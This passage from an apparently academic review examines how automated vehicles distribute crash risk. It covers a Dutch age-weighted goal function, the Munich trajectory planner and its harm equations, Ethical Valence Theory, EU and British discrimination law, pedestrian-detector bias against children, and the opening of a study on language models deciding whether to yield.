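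The car would hit the older person every time even when opinion is almost evenly split. Between someone of 80 or over and someone aged 50 to 70, the predicted split is 58 to 42, and the data do not establish that participants had any preference. A designer could instead make the car choose at random in the same proportions as the participants, but the 82-year-old in the first example would still bear 85 per cent of the risk.

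Age can also outweigh the severity of the harm and the victim's own conduct. The coefficient is 0.45 for severe injury and −0.70 for death. Killing the 82-year-old scores −0.70, while severely injuring the 35-year-old scores 0.45 − 1.77 = −1.32, so the car kills the older person rather than severely injure the younger one. The table also includes two cases in which both people would suffer the same harm.

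| What happens to the 82-year-old | Score | What happens to the 35-year-old | Score | Car harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | −0.70 | Is severely injured | −1.32 | the 82-year-old |
| Is hit on a pedestrian crossing | −1.89 | Is hit after stepping out while distracted | −3.17 | the 82-year-old |
| Is hit on a pedestrian crossing | −1.89 | Is hit after running out without looking | −1.77 | the 35-year-old |

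In the second row, the car spares someone who was not paying attention and instead hits someone who is using a crossing correctly. The older person's blameless conduct outweighs age only in the third row, where the younger person is entirely to blame, and then by only 0.12.

### How reliable the coefficients are

Fair innings implies that children should have the most protection, since they have lived the least. In the severe-harm model, people aged 20 to 49 have more. A car that followed the published numbers would therefore hit a child rather than someone in that age group, even though the difference between them is probably due to chance. The two coefficients differ by 0.47, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.39 for that difference, so the true difference could easily be zero. The estimate for people aged 20 to 49 is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval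 runs from about −0.5 to −3.0, so the predicted 85 per cent could be anything from 63 to 95 per cent.

The positive coefficient for severe injury means only that participants preferred it to death, the sole alternative in the severe-harm scenarios. Neither level served as a zero point, so only the gap of 1.15 between their coefficients can be interpreted. It is harder to explain why participants appear to have disliked a brief detour through a bus lane more than speeding in a residential area, or why people aged 50 to 70 have the least protection in the minor-harm model.

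The researchers tested how well the approach predicts choices by fitting a model to four fifths of the data and checking it against the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The model predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They used a simplified model for this test because many of the original coefficients were too closely correlated to separate. They dropped or merged several, including those for the two oldest groups in the severe-harm model, so the test does not directly validate the age coefficients in the table.

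Gros and colleagues report low agreement among the participants. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The team regards this as a normal feature of moral judgement and says that its function represents the average view of a group of students. It leaves open whose preferences should count when people disagree. This is a serious problem when the weights depend on age, because the group with the most protection from severe harm is the one that most participants belonged to or would soon join, and nobody from the group with the least protection took part.

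The format of a survey can change the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed people traffic scenes either as simple drawings or as 3D animations. Those who saw the animations gave more importance to physical harm and vulnerability, and less to damage to the car. The experiment that produced the age coefficients used only text.

### Choosing by age and defending the choice

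Participants could have ignored age and based their choices on the other five attributes, so the coefficients are some evidence that age influenced them. But when asked which attributes a car should always consider, only 10 per cent chose fair innings, and 12 per cent said a car should never consider it. Some doubted that they had applied it consistently. Gros and colleagues see a gap between what participants said and what they chose.

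*Ethical autonomous vehicles* (Saarinen 2024), a Finnish master's thesis, suggests an explanation. Saarinen interviewed five people at length about dilemmas of this kind and used a group discussion to look for a majority view. He reports "fierce opposition" to ranking people by traits such as age, and suggests that people favour such rankings only in studies where they do not have to defend them. The sample is far too small to show what the public thinks, and Saarinen, who calls the ranking immoral, is not neutral. Still, the explanation fits the Dutch results quite well. It matters for the law because a company that has to justify unequal treatment in court must give reasons, which a record of what people clicked does not supply.

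### Justifying the age coefficient in law

The age coefficient is a value weight, although the function adds it to the score instead of multiplying the harm by it. A developer could not defend it as a prediction of injury, because the function already scores physical harm separately. An accurate prediction would often be a reason to protect the older person, who is more likely to die in a comparable crash.

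EU law already settles most severe-harm cases. A fully automated car that used the severe-harm coefficients in an unavoidable choice between lives could not lawfully get approval, because of the EU vehicle regulation's ban on weighting. The minor-harm coefficients are less clearly unlawful, because a small fracture is not a risk to life. Their legality would depend mainly on national law.

If a law like Britain's Equality Act applied, the weight would have to pass the proportionality test. Matching public preference would be a weak aim even with a representative survey, and this survey of 87 people on a campus was not representative. Saving years of life is a better aim, but the coefficients don't match it. They give more weight to protecting a 35-year-old than a child, and they shrink from −1.77 at age 49 to −0.33 at age 50, although a 50-year-old has almost as many years left as a 49-year-old.

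Driving more slowly near pedestrians would also save years of life, for people of every age. The harm to older people is even harder to defend, because a vehicle following the function would kill an 82-year-old to spare a 35-year-old an injury. A larger and more representative survey could smooth out the anomalies in the numbers, but it might still produce a function with this result.

The Dutch researchers say little about discrimination law. In the article on the goal function, they mention once that German law prohibits putting younger people first, but they do not discuss the EU ban or what either prohibition means for their coefficients. The team's earlier article, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), leaves the choice of attributes to the legislator and says that the researchers lack the legitimacy to make it. The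 team also plans a "governance loop", a regular review of the car's rules against legal and moral limits. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the goal function, describes the approach as adaptable to new regulations. For the function to comply with the existing EU ban, the review would have to remove age from its choices about risks to life.

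The team does discuss the discrimination that unrepresentative training data can cause. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) recommends an explicit goal function partly because people can inspect it. This transparency is an advantage, but it also makes direct discrimination easy to prove.

### Deleting age from the function

Removing fair innings would take out the only attribute that gives the victim's age, but age could still affect the others. One participant would rather let someone over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong trauma. If the software predicted longer-lasting trauma for younger victims, the coefficients for psychological harm would favour them. The effect could be even larger for responsibility. Software might rate a five-year-old who runs into the road as blameless, because small children do not understand traffic,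 and rate an adult who does the same as fully responsible. That difference is worth 1.89 points in the severe-harm model, more than any of the age coefficients.

Neither attribute matches age closely enough to be a stand-in for it under the strict British test, so a claimant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination. The operator would have a reasonable defence for using responsibility, because a child's inability to judge traffic is a good reason not to blame the child. But in a choice between lives, the EU ban might still apply if the software inferred responsibility from the victim's age rather than from what the victim did.

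How the developer removes the attribute also matters. Setting the age coefficients to zero leaves the other coefficients unchanged, and those were estimated with age in the model. Refitting the model to the same answers without age is riskier, because the participants saw the victims' ages and some of the influence of age on their choices could shift into other coefficients. This is a real risk here because 13 pairs of coefficients in the severe-harm model had a correlation above 0.8. A new survey that never mentions age would avoid the problem.

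A new survey could also restore vulnerability, which the law treats more favourably than age. In the team's earlier study, 100 people on campus rated the relevance of ten attributes on a scale from 1 to 5. For life-threatening situations, they gave vulnerability 3.55 and fair innings 3.08, while a person's value to society came last with 1.86. Most of those who explained their rating of vulnerability said that disabled people may be less able to get out of the way. The team was supposed to keep the five highest-ranked attributes for the later experiment, but it included fair innings and left out vulnerability without explaining why. The resulting function therefore has a weight for age but none for vulnerability.

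### An Australian survey without personal characteristics

Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, left age, sex and race out of a survey of Australian adults from the start, for an ethical rather than a legal reason. Rafiee distinguishes arbitrary discrimination from discrimination with a relevant justification, such as refusing to employ a blind person as an air traffic controller, and considers choosing crash victims by age as arbitrary as choosing them by race. Rafiee cites the German ethics commission's rule that people come before animals, but not its rule against distinguishing between people by personal features.

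Respondents to the Australian survey judged six accidents. For each one, they read a note on the legal position, for example that the pedestrians were crossing illegally and so were at fault. They could choose a particular outcome or let the car pick at random among the outcomes that could be justified. The random option was the most popular in five of the six accidents, but a lottery scored only 2.39 out of 5 in the Dutch team's earlier study. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the Australian survey limited the random choice to justifiable outcomes.

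The exception was an accident in which a pallet falls from a truck. The car can let its passenger die, kill a motorcyclist who has no helmet, or severely injure one in full protective gear. Most respondents chose the injury. Rafiee derives from this a rule that a car should always choose injury over death. The Dutch function breaks this rule in the case where the 82-year-old is killed. The rule does not depend on age or sex, but it sends the car towards the rider who took precautions.

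These results cannot show that Australians oppose ranking people by age, because nobody asked them about it. Rafiee also does not report how many people took part. The legal notes may have influenced the answers, since respondents who had just read that the pedestrians were at fault might well be more willing to let them be harmed. When Rafiee set the random option aside, respondents preferred harm to fall on those who had caused the danger, even if more people died. Rafiee turns this preference into a second rule, under which a car would drive into five people crossing illegally rather than swerve into one cyclist.

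That rule does not mention personal characteristics either, but it could disadvantage some groups. Young children and people with certain cognitive disabilities are more likely to cross at the wrong moment, so the rule would put them in more danger than other pedestrians. Under a law like Britain's, this could be indirect discrimination, and the operator would have to show that protecting people who obey the rules justifies it. Rafiee's survey did not give the pedestrians' ages, so it cannot show whether respondents would have made the same choice if the five had been children. Several of the Dutch participants said responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child.

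## Driving software that distributes risk: the Munich trajectory planner

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich gave their driving software rules for dividing risk between people, whoever they are, whereas the Dutch researchers gave theirs numbers for the victim's age. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner in a preprint, and several later projects build on or respond to the journal version (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023). The planner handles ordinary driving as well as emergencies, and it estimates injuries without using anyone's age or sex. This helps it comply with the German and European bans on weighting, but it also means the planner treats an 80-year-old pedestrian as no more fragile than a 25-year-old.

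### From possible paths to risks

Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths that vary in speed and position across the road, each covering the next two seconds. It discards paths that the car physically cannot follow. If alternatives remain, it also discards paths that lead to a collision or exceed a cap on risk. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score, and the car follows the path with the lowest score until the next round.

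For each path, the planner estimates the risk to every detected road user and to the car's passengers. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, as in the general scoring formula. A neural network predicts each road user's position from the layout of the road and up to two seconds of past movement. The prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position, and the probability of a collision is the part of that distribution that overlaps with the car.

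The harm estimate takes two equations. The first gives the change in velocity that road user A undergoes in a collision with road user B:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction in front of it gives the lighter party most of the jolt. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The second equation turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

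H_A = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

*H* is the probability of an injury of at least grade 3 on a standard medical scale that runs to 6, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection, who suffer more harm at the same change in velocity. A road user's risk on a given path is the maximum of probability times harm over the two seconds.

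### Four principles and a cap on risk

The planner then combines the individual risks R₁ to Rₙ according to four principles, each of which has its own cost:

- Least total risk: J_B = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ, the average risk.
- Equality: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs, which grows as risks become more unequal.
- Protection of the worst-off: J_M = (max Hᵢ)^γ, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks this term, which would otherwise dwarf the rest because it ignores probability.
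- Responsibility: J_R = Σᵢ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just below 1 and measures how far person *i* is to blame for the danger.

The total cost of risk is a weighted sum:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first three principles can conflict. Geisslinger (2024) gives an example in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the planner. Under option A, one person has an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and a second person is safe. Under option B, the first person has a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4, and the second has a 20 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 under both options. Equality favours B because the gap between the two risks is 0.08 instead of 0.48, but protecting the worst-off favours A because nobody can suffer a harm greater than 0.6.

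Before this weighing, the cap rules out paths that are too dangerous for even one person. In one simulation, a car without a cap overtakes a slow scooter on a country road despite oncoming trucks. With a cap of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter. If every available path exceeds the cap, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises J_risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example and left the final choice to society. For the thesis, Geisslinger derived weights from an online survey with nine questions like the one above, which 247 people answered seriously enough to be included. Four fifths of them were men, and most were German. The average weights were 0.53 for minimising total risk, 0.35 for protecting the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of respondents, compared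 with about 7 per cent for people answering at random.

The Munich survey also turns answers into weights, but it avoids the main legal problem of the Dutch survey. Participants saw two anonymous figures, and the weights apply to principles, so no answer could lower the value of a particular kind of person. The choice of principles still affects groups differently, because the equality principle benefits pedestrians and cyclists most.

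### Results by type of road user

Geisslinger tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The table shows the total harm from all simulated collisions. The combined planner uses the survey weights, the selfish one minimises only the risk to its own car, and the standard one does not factor in risk.

| Planner | Own car | Others | Of these, vulnerable road users | Total |
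|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56 per cent and raised harm to its own car by 6 per cent. The predicted risk to its own car rose by about half on average, from a very low level. The equality principle protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was 36 per cent higher than when the planner minimised total risk. Among the planners that consider risk, the one using the principle meant to protect the worst-off protected vulnerable road users least. That principle ignores probability, so it may accept a likely serious injury to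 avoid a slightly worse one that would almost never happen.

These totals come from few crashes. A single victim can add at most 1 to the harm, so the difference of 1.91 between the selfish and combined planners could come from a handful of collisions. In the earlier test with equal weights, harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners. The other road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so neither test included the responsibility principle.

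The cap reduced harm more than the choice between selfish and shared risk did. With a cap of one in 100,000, total harm under the combined planner fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and its distribution among road users hardly changed. A cap ten times stricter brought total harm back up to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic did not brake for a car that slowed down. This result is useful to a regulator because a cap protects everyone without requiring a choice between people.

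### What the planner knows about people

| Fact | How the planner uses it |
|---|---|
| Protected by a vehicle or not | selects the harm curve |
| Mass, speed and angle of impact | determine the change in velocity |
| Past movement | predicts the chance of a collision |
| Rule-breaking | can reduce the weight of a person's risk |
| Age, sex, disability, quality of life | not used |
| Number of people in a vehicle | not used |

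Most of the facts the planner uses concern what people are doing or travelling in. Its use of mass favours people in small cars, because they change velocity more in a collision with something heavier. The planner would therefore tend to keep away from the small car in Goodall's patent example, whereas the patented system moves towards it. If the software estimated each pedestrian's mass, that could indicate the person's age, but the effect would be tiny. A 25 kg child hit by a 1,500 kg car undergoes only about 4 per cent more change in velocity than an 80 kg adult hit by the same car.

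The sensors cannot detect how many people are in a vehicle, so a full minibus counts as one road user. "Least total risk" therefore means the least risk per road user detected, which may differ a good deal from the fewest people hurt.

Geisslinger checks the planner against German and European requirements and finds that it complies with both bans on weighting by personal characteristics. This is correct for the planner's explicit inputs, but Geisslinger acknowledges in the thesis that poorer detection of some groups could still bias the results. Geisslinger also treats the harm curves and the equality principle together as meeting the EU experts' Recommendation 5, although equalising risks in one encounter does not necessarily lower a group's share of harm over a year.

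The claim that the planner respects the German commission's ban on offsetting victims is weaker. Geisslinger argues that the software reduces risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. But the commission accepted such programming only if it lowered every road user's risk equally, whereas the first principle lets a gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. The planner also weighs people's risks this way when they are already in front of the car. Section 1e does not include the ban on offsetting, so the conflict would not by itself prevent approval in Germany.

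### Responsibility as a reason to bear more risk

The responsibility term works as a discount on the first principle, although it looks like a fourth. Combining the two gives (w_B / n) Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ, so 1 − rᵢ is a value weight. If a pedestrian who crosses on red has an *r* of 0.5, that pedestrian's risk counts half. Suppose the pedestrian faces a risk of 0.10 if the car stays in its lane, and a cyclist obeying the rules faces 0.06 if it swerves. On the first principle alone, the car swerves. With the discount, the pedestrian's risk counts as 0.05, so the car stays in its lane, although staying carries the higher actual risk.

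Geisslinger and colleagues want the discount to be small enough that it never favors endangering the person at fault. But the preprint's formula omits the division by *n* that the thesis includes, so with five risks in the sum, any *r* above 0.2 would make the first principle favor raising that person's risk.

The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. The first is breaking traffic rules. For each road user, the software calculates the area the person could physically and legally reach. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the planner holds that person responsible, because they would have to break a rule to be there. The second ground is mass, so everyone in a motor vehicle bears a little responsibility for the danger they bring to the road. The third is room for manoeuvre, so a driver who could run into the vehicle ahead is responsible for avoiding it.

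People who create a danger have a weaker complaint if some of it falls on them. The discount might also deter pedestrians who would step in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. Both reasons concern conduct, which the bans on using personal characteristics do not cover. The German Constitutional Court also relied on conduct when it distinguished hijackers from their passengers.

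However, software cannot reliably determine who is to blame. Geisslinger describes a vehicle that seems to be at fault but is only reacting to another one beyond the range of the car's sensors. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker. Children break traffic rules more often than adults, so the discount could indirectly disadvantage them. Excusing them would require the software to estimate age. The team has not set values of *r* for particular violations. Until it does, the discount is best reserved for heavy vehicles, where the planner does not have to infer why someone acted as they did.

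### Later planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues report that critics accuse the Munich team of taking some ethical principles out of context and of combining principles that may directly conflict. The thesis offers some support for the second criticism. In a few of the 2,000 scenarios, the best paths under different principles ended more than ten metres apart after two seconds. The car's path then depends on how the principles are weighted, which the principles themselves don't determine.

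Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner ignores differences in how two parties experience the same encounter, which is only partly right. The harm equations assign different injuries to a cyclist and a driver in the same collision. But the planner does not account for how well other road users can predict the car, whereas the one Tolksdorf's team tested does. With that planner, the car may merge into a narrow gap when the other driver has it in full view, but it slows down and waits for a larger gap when it is harder to predict. This could help anyone who finds the car difficult to see or anticipate, and the software would not need information about why.

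*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) contains the clearest adjustment for vulnerability. Li and Okhrin trained driving software by trial and error in a simulator that replays recorded American traffic. They kept the Munich harm equations and the first three principles but dropped the responsibility principle. The software earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user. It also had to keep a separate cost, calculated from the Munich principles, below a limit. Li and Okhrin report that the software reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with.

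The penalty of 15 for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist is one and a half times the penalty for one with a vehicle. It is cruder than a harm curve because it does not depend on speed, so nudging a cyclist at walking pace loses more points than a head-on crash between two cars. Leaving the road also loses 15, so these penalties alone do not favour driving into a ditch to avoid a pedestrian. In the separate risk cost, Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally, though they suggest that developers could add extra weights for vulnerable ones. Such weights would depend on how people travel, a basis that discrimination law seldom restricts. An inspector could read the weights in the code, but would find it much harder to establish how they had affected the trained network's behaviour.

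Critics have also complained that the Munich planner does not make clear how its designers chose the principles or settled conflicts between them. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, respond with a method for checking a planner's output. It scores each path by how well it serves the interests of everyone affected, with an adjustable weight for each party:

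score = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (how well the path serves party *i*)

The factor B(w) falls as the weights become less equal, and reaches zero if any party has a weight of zero. In their example, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. The parties are the cyclist, the car's driver and a policymaker who wants drivers to obey the rules. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst.

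That result shows that equal weights do not necessarily protect the vulnerable. The cyclist's interests had one third of the weight, and the other two parties' interests did not include the cyclist's safety. The balance factor does not help, because it multiplies every path's score by the same number and so cannot change which path the planner chooses. An auditor could use it to detect that someone has been ignored, but a cap on risk would do more for the cyclist.

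### Ethical Valence Theory

Three years before the Munich article appeared in a journal, a French team proposed Ethical Valence Theory, a method that openly ranks people. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) treat every road user as having a claim to be kept safe by the car, which is stronger the worse the person's injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. Unlike the Munich planner, the method operates only in dilemmas.

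Evans and colleagues give an example of a ranking, based on age and type of road user:

1. pedestrians up to 18
2. pedestrians of 65 or over
3. vehicle passengers up to 18
4. vehicle passengers of 65 or over
5. adult pedestrians
6. adult vehicle passengers

The ranking is based on studies suggesting that Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. Yet an adult pedestrian ranks below a 70-year-old in a car, who has far more protection, so age often outweighs vulnerability.

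A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked person unless this would put its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. A severe risk is roughly a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. For a pedestrian, Evans and colleagues set the threshold at a change in velocity of 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h).

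They apply both profiles to a car that must hit another car, a pedestrian in the youngest group, or a wall.

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would severely endanger the passengers, so the altruistic car runs over the young pedestrian. The egoistic car hits the wall, because the danger to the pedestrian would also be severe. At 27 km/h, neither danger counts as severe, and each car does the opposite. The profile names therefore don't reliably indicate what the car will do, and a small change in speed near a threshold could change who is hit.

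A car that used this ranking in a choice between lives would break both the German and the EU ban, because it ranks a child above an adult on the same crossing purely because of age. Evans and colleagues present the work as a "what if" study and do not recommend these settings. They recognise that the German commission's rule 9 would probably allow only categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. With only those categories, the theory would differ little from a planner that estimates harm.

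They also note that age can enter their theory in two ways. A society may care more about the young or the old, which affects the valence. An older person is also more likely to die in a collision, which affects the claim. The Munich planner excludes both, though the case for excluding the higher risk of death is much less obvious.

### Age and sex in the harm estimate

Goodall cites a threefold difference in deaths by age and a 28 per cent difference by sex, but these figures apply to people in vehicles, and developers could not simply transfer them to pedestrians. Evans and colleagues call age an important factor in pedestrian injuries, but their pedestrian threshold comes from a curve that averages over all ages. Their thresholds for car occupants come from crashes involving people aged 16 to 55 and are probably too high for older people.

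A developer could add age to the Munich harm curve by subtracting another term, c_age, in its exponent. If a collision would seriously injure a young pedestrian with a probability of 0.1 and an old one with a probability of 0.3, c_age is 1.35 for the old pedestrian. If the same term applied at every speed, a faster crash that seriously injured the young pedestrian with a probability of 0.5 would do the same to the old one with a probability of 0.79. The old pedestrian's risk would then be 1.6 times the young one's, down from 3 times, so a fixed rule that old people are three times as fragile would be wrong at most speeds.

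The following example uses invented probabilities of death. A car must choose between two paths. One gives a 25-year-old pedestrian a 0.2 chance of being hit, and the other gives an 80-year-old the same chance. If hit, the younger person would have a 0.1 chance of dying and the older a 0.3 chance. The younger would otherwise live another 60 years and the older another 9.

| What the planner minimises | Path towards the 25-year-old | Path towards the 80-year-old | Car goes towards |
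|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | the 25-year-old |
| Expected years lost | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.06 × 9 = 0.54 | the 80-year-old |
| Expected deaths, with age left out | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | neither; another rule decides |

Over 1,000 such encounters, always steering towards the younger person would cause 20 deaths and 1,200 lost years of life. Always steering towards the older one would cause 60 deaths and 540 lost years. Alternating would cause 40 deaths and 870 lost years.

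The first two rows use identical predictions, but one counts deaths and the other counts years of life lost. Both use age to estimate what will happen, but counting years also uses it to decide how much each death matters, which makes the remaining years a value weight. Insurers use similar averages to set prices, but they can refund people they overcharge.

If the Munich planner's harm estimate included age, all three of its main principles would favour the 80-year-old. The path towards the older person would have the higher total risk, the larger gap between the two risks and the worse possible injury. No principle would offset the others, so the planner would choose the path towards the younger person whenever the chances of a collision were equal.

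### Can a planner predict injury from age without discriminating?

If a law like Britain's Equality Act applied, the 25-year-old would have a good case that the first rule is direct discrimination. The car came towards her because the other pedestrian was older, and an accurate prediction is no defence in itself. But the operator could try to justify treating people differently by age. Preventing deaths is a stronger aim than following public opinion, and the rule would lead to 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 encounters than alternating. The operator would still have to show that it could recognise age reliably, and that driving more slowly would not have had a similar effect.

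Using sex in the same way would be harder to defend, because British law has no general justification for direct sex discrimination. Even with a 28 per cent difference, the car would steer towards the man whenever the chances of a collision were equal. Some of that difference may come from the size of the cars that women travel in, which the Munich planner already accounts for through mass.

Leaving age out works against the 80-year-old. If the car alternates, it hits both groups equally often, but 30 of the 40 people it kills are old. A claimant could call this indirect discrimination, because the neutral harm curve puts older people at a disadvantage. Much would depend on whether a court counted collisions or deaths. Deaths seem the better measure, since the software exists to reduce injury. The age-blind estimate is also too high by 0.1 for the younger person and too low by 0.1 for the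 older one. Sargeant and Magnusson think this kind of unequal error could expose a developer to liability.

The operator has a strong answer in a choice between lives, because the EU rule forbids "any weighting" by personal characteristics and the stricter reading of section 1e also covers injury predictions. That answer is not available in ordinary driving, where a planner that underestimates the harm to older people will pass them too fast and too close even when nobody else is in danger.

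The developer can correct this without identifying anyone's age, by using the older person's harm curve for every pedestrian. Suppose the cap on risk is one in 100,000. With a harm of 0.1, the car's chance of hitting someone may be as high as one in 10,000. With a harm of 0.3, the limit is one in 30,000, so the car has to slow down or leave more room. The 25-year-old gets more protection than the cap requires, and the passengers arrive a little later. This should make dilemmas like the one between the two pedestrians rarer, but it would not decide that one, because their scores would still be equal.

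## Pedestrian detectors and language models with unequal results that nobody programmed

The Munich planner applies the same harm curve to every pedestrian, but it can protect only the people its sensors detect. Detection software learns from labelled images and may miss some kinds of people more often than others, although no designer chose that result. Language models, which some researchers now use to make driving decisions, have also treated people differently in tests. Neither system's code contains a weight for personal characteristics that an inspector could find, so evidence of unequal treatment has to come from testing, which requires someone to record the characteristics the system should ignore.

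### How often detectors miss people

Researchers usually report a pedestrian detector's miss rate, the share of pedestrians in a set of images whom the software fails to detect. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) compared 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. Most also missed women more often than men, but that difference could have been due to chance. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported that several detectors performed worse on people with darker skin.

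In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. They counted only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, who are easier to detect. The table gives the average miss rates from the revised version of the study. The skin-tone figures come from a single American dataset, so they are comparable only with each other.

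| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

The study is best known for a finding that its revised version does not support. In August 2023, King's College London announced large gaps by age and race in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* gives the skin-tone gap at that stage as 7.52 per cent. The revised version has the same number of images and labels, but its gap is 0.44 percentage points in the other direction. Three of the eight detectors showed a statistically significant difference, and all three missed people with lighter skin more often.

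The finding that detectors miss children more often than adults has held up much better. The gap appeared with every detector, although the four datasets contain only 591 children. It was also larger, in relative terms, for the more accurate detectors. CSP, one of the weakest, missed 38 per cent of adults and 50 per cent of children, whereas Faster R-CNN missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children. Li and colleagues suspect that size is the main cause, because children fill fewer pixels and small figures of any age are harder to detect. The training data may add to the problem. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) points out that standard datasets have no age labels and often include too few young pedestrians.

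Six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men, but only in the dark. The study does not establish why.

Posture also affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or were seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car are. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. The study did not test age, but a parked car hides more of a child than of an adult.

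Wheelchair users are harder to study because few driving datasets label them. Tests usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as the software finds more objects of a given type and mislabels fewer others as that type. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that an older detector, CenterPoint, scored 46.5 for pedestrians and 0.5 for wheelchairs on the driving dataset Argoverse 2. A car could still brake for wheelchair users despite such a low score, because software that mistakes a wheelchair user for someone on foot earns no credit for the wheelchair but still detects a person.

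None of these studies tested the complete system of a working driverless taxi, which combines many images a second with data from other sensors. Tests of cars on sale also often fail to show whether results differ between groups of pedestrians. For example, the American motoring organisation AAA (2025) used an adult dummy to measure how well recent models brake for pedestrians by day and by night.

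### A missed detection as a weight of zero

A person whom the software has not detected adds nothing to the score of any path, as if their value weight were zero. Even a very low weight would be better. If a pedestrian with a weight of 0.1 steps onto an empty road, the path ahead still scores worse than braking, so the car brakes. With a weight of zero, nothing in the scores would make the car slow down, even though braking would endanger nobody else.

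If a car had to rely on a single image, the average miss rates in the table would give a child an average weight of 0.56 and an adult 0.76. Repeated images bring both figures close to 1, but they can make the remaining misses more unequal. If misses were independent, the car would miss a child three times in a row in 8.5 per cent of cases and an adult in 1.3 per cent, so the ratio between the two would grow from less than 2 to more than 6. Real misses are not independent, because whatever hides a child in one image tends to hide the child in the next. Late detection is also dangerous, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second.

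### Language models that decide whether to stop

A language model can detect a pedestrian correctly and still treat that person worse than others. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on photographs of real traffic in which a pedestrian was about to cross. The researchers used an image-reading model to describe the photographs, edited out any mention of the pedestrian's sex, and kept 3,157 of the descriptions. They then added a personal characteristic, changed nothing else, and asked four models whether the car should stop.

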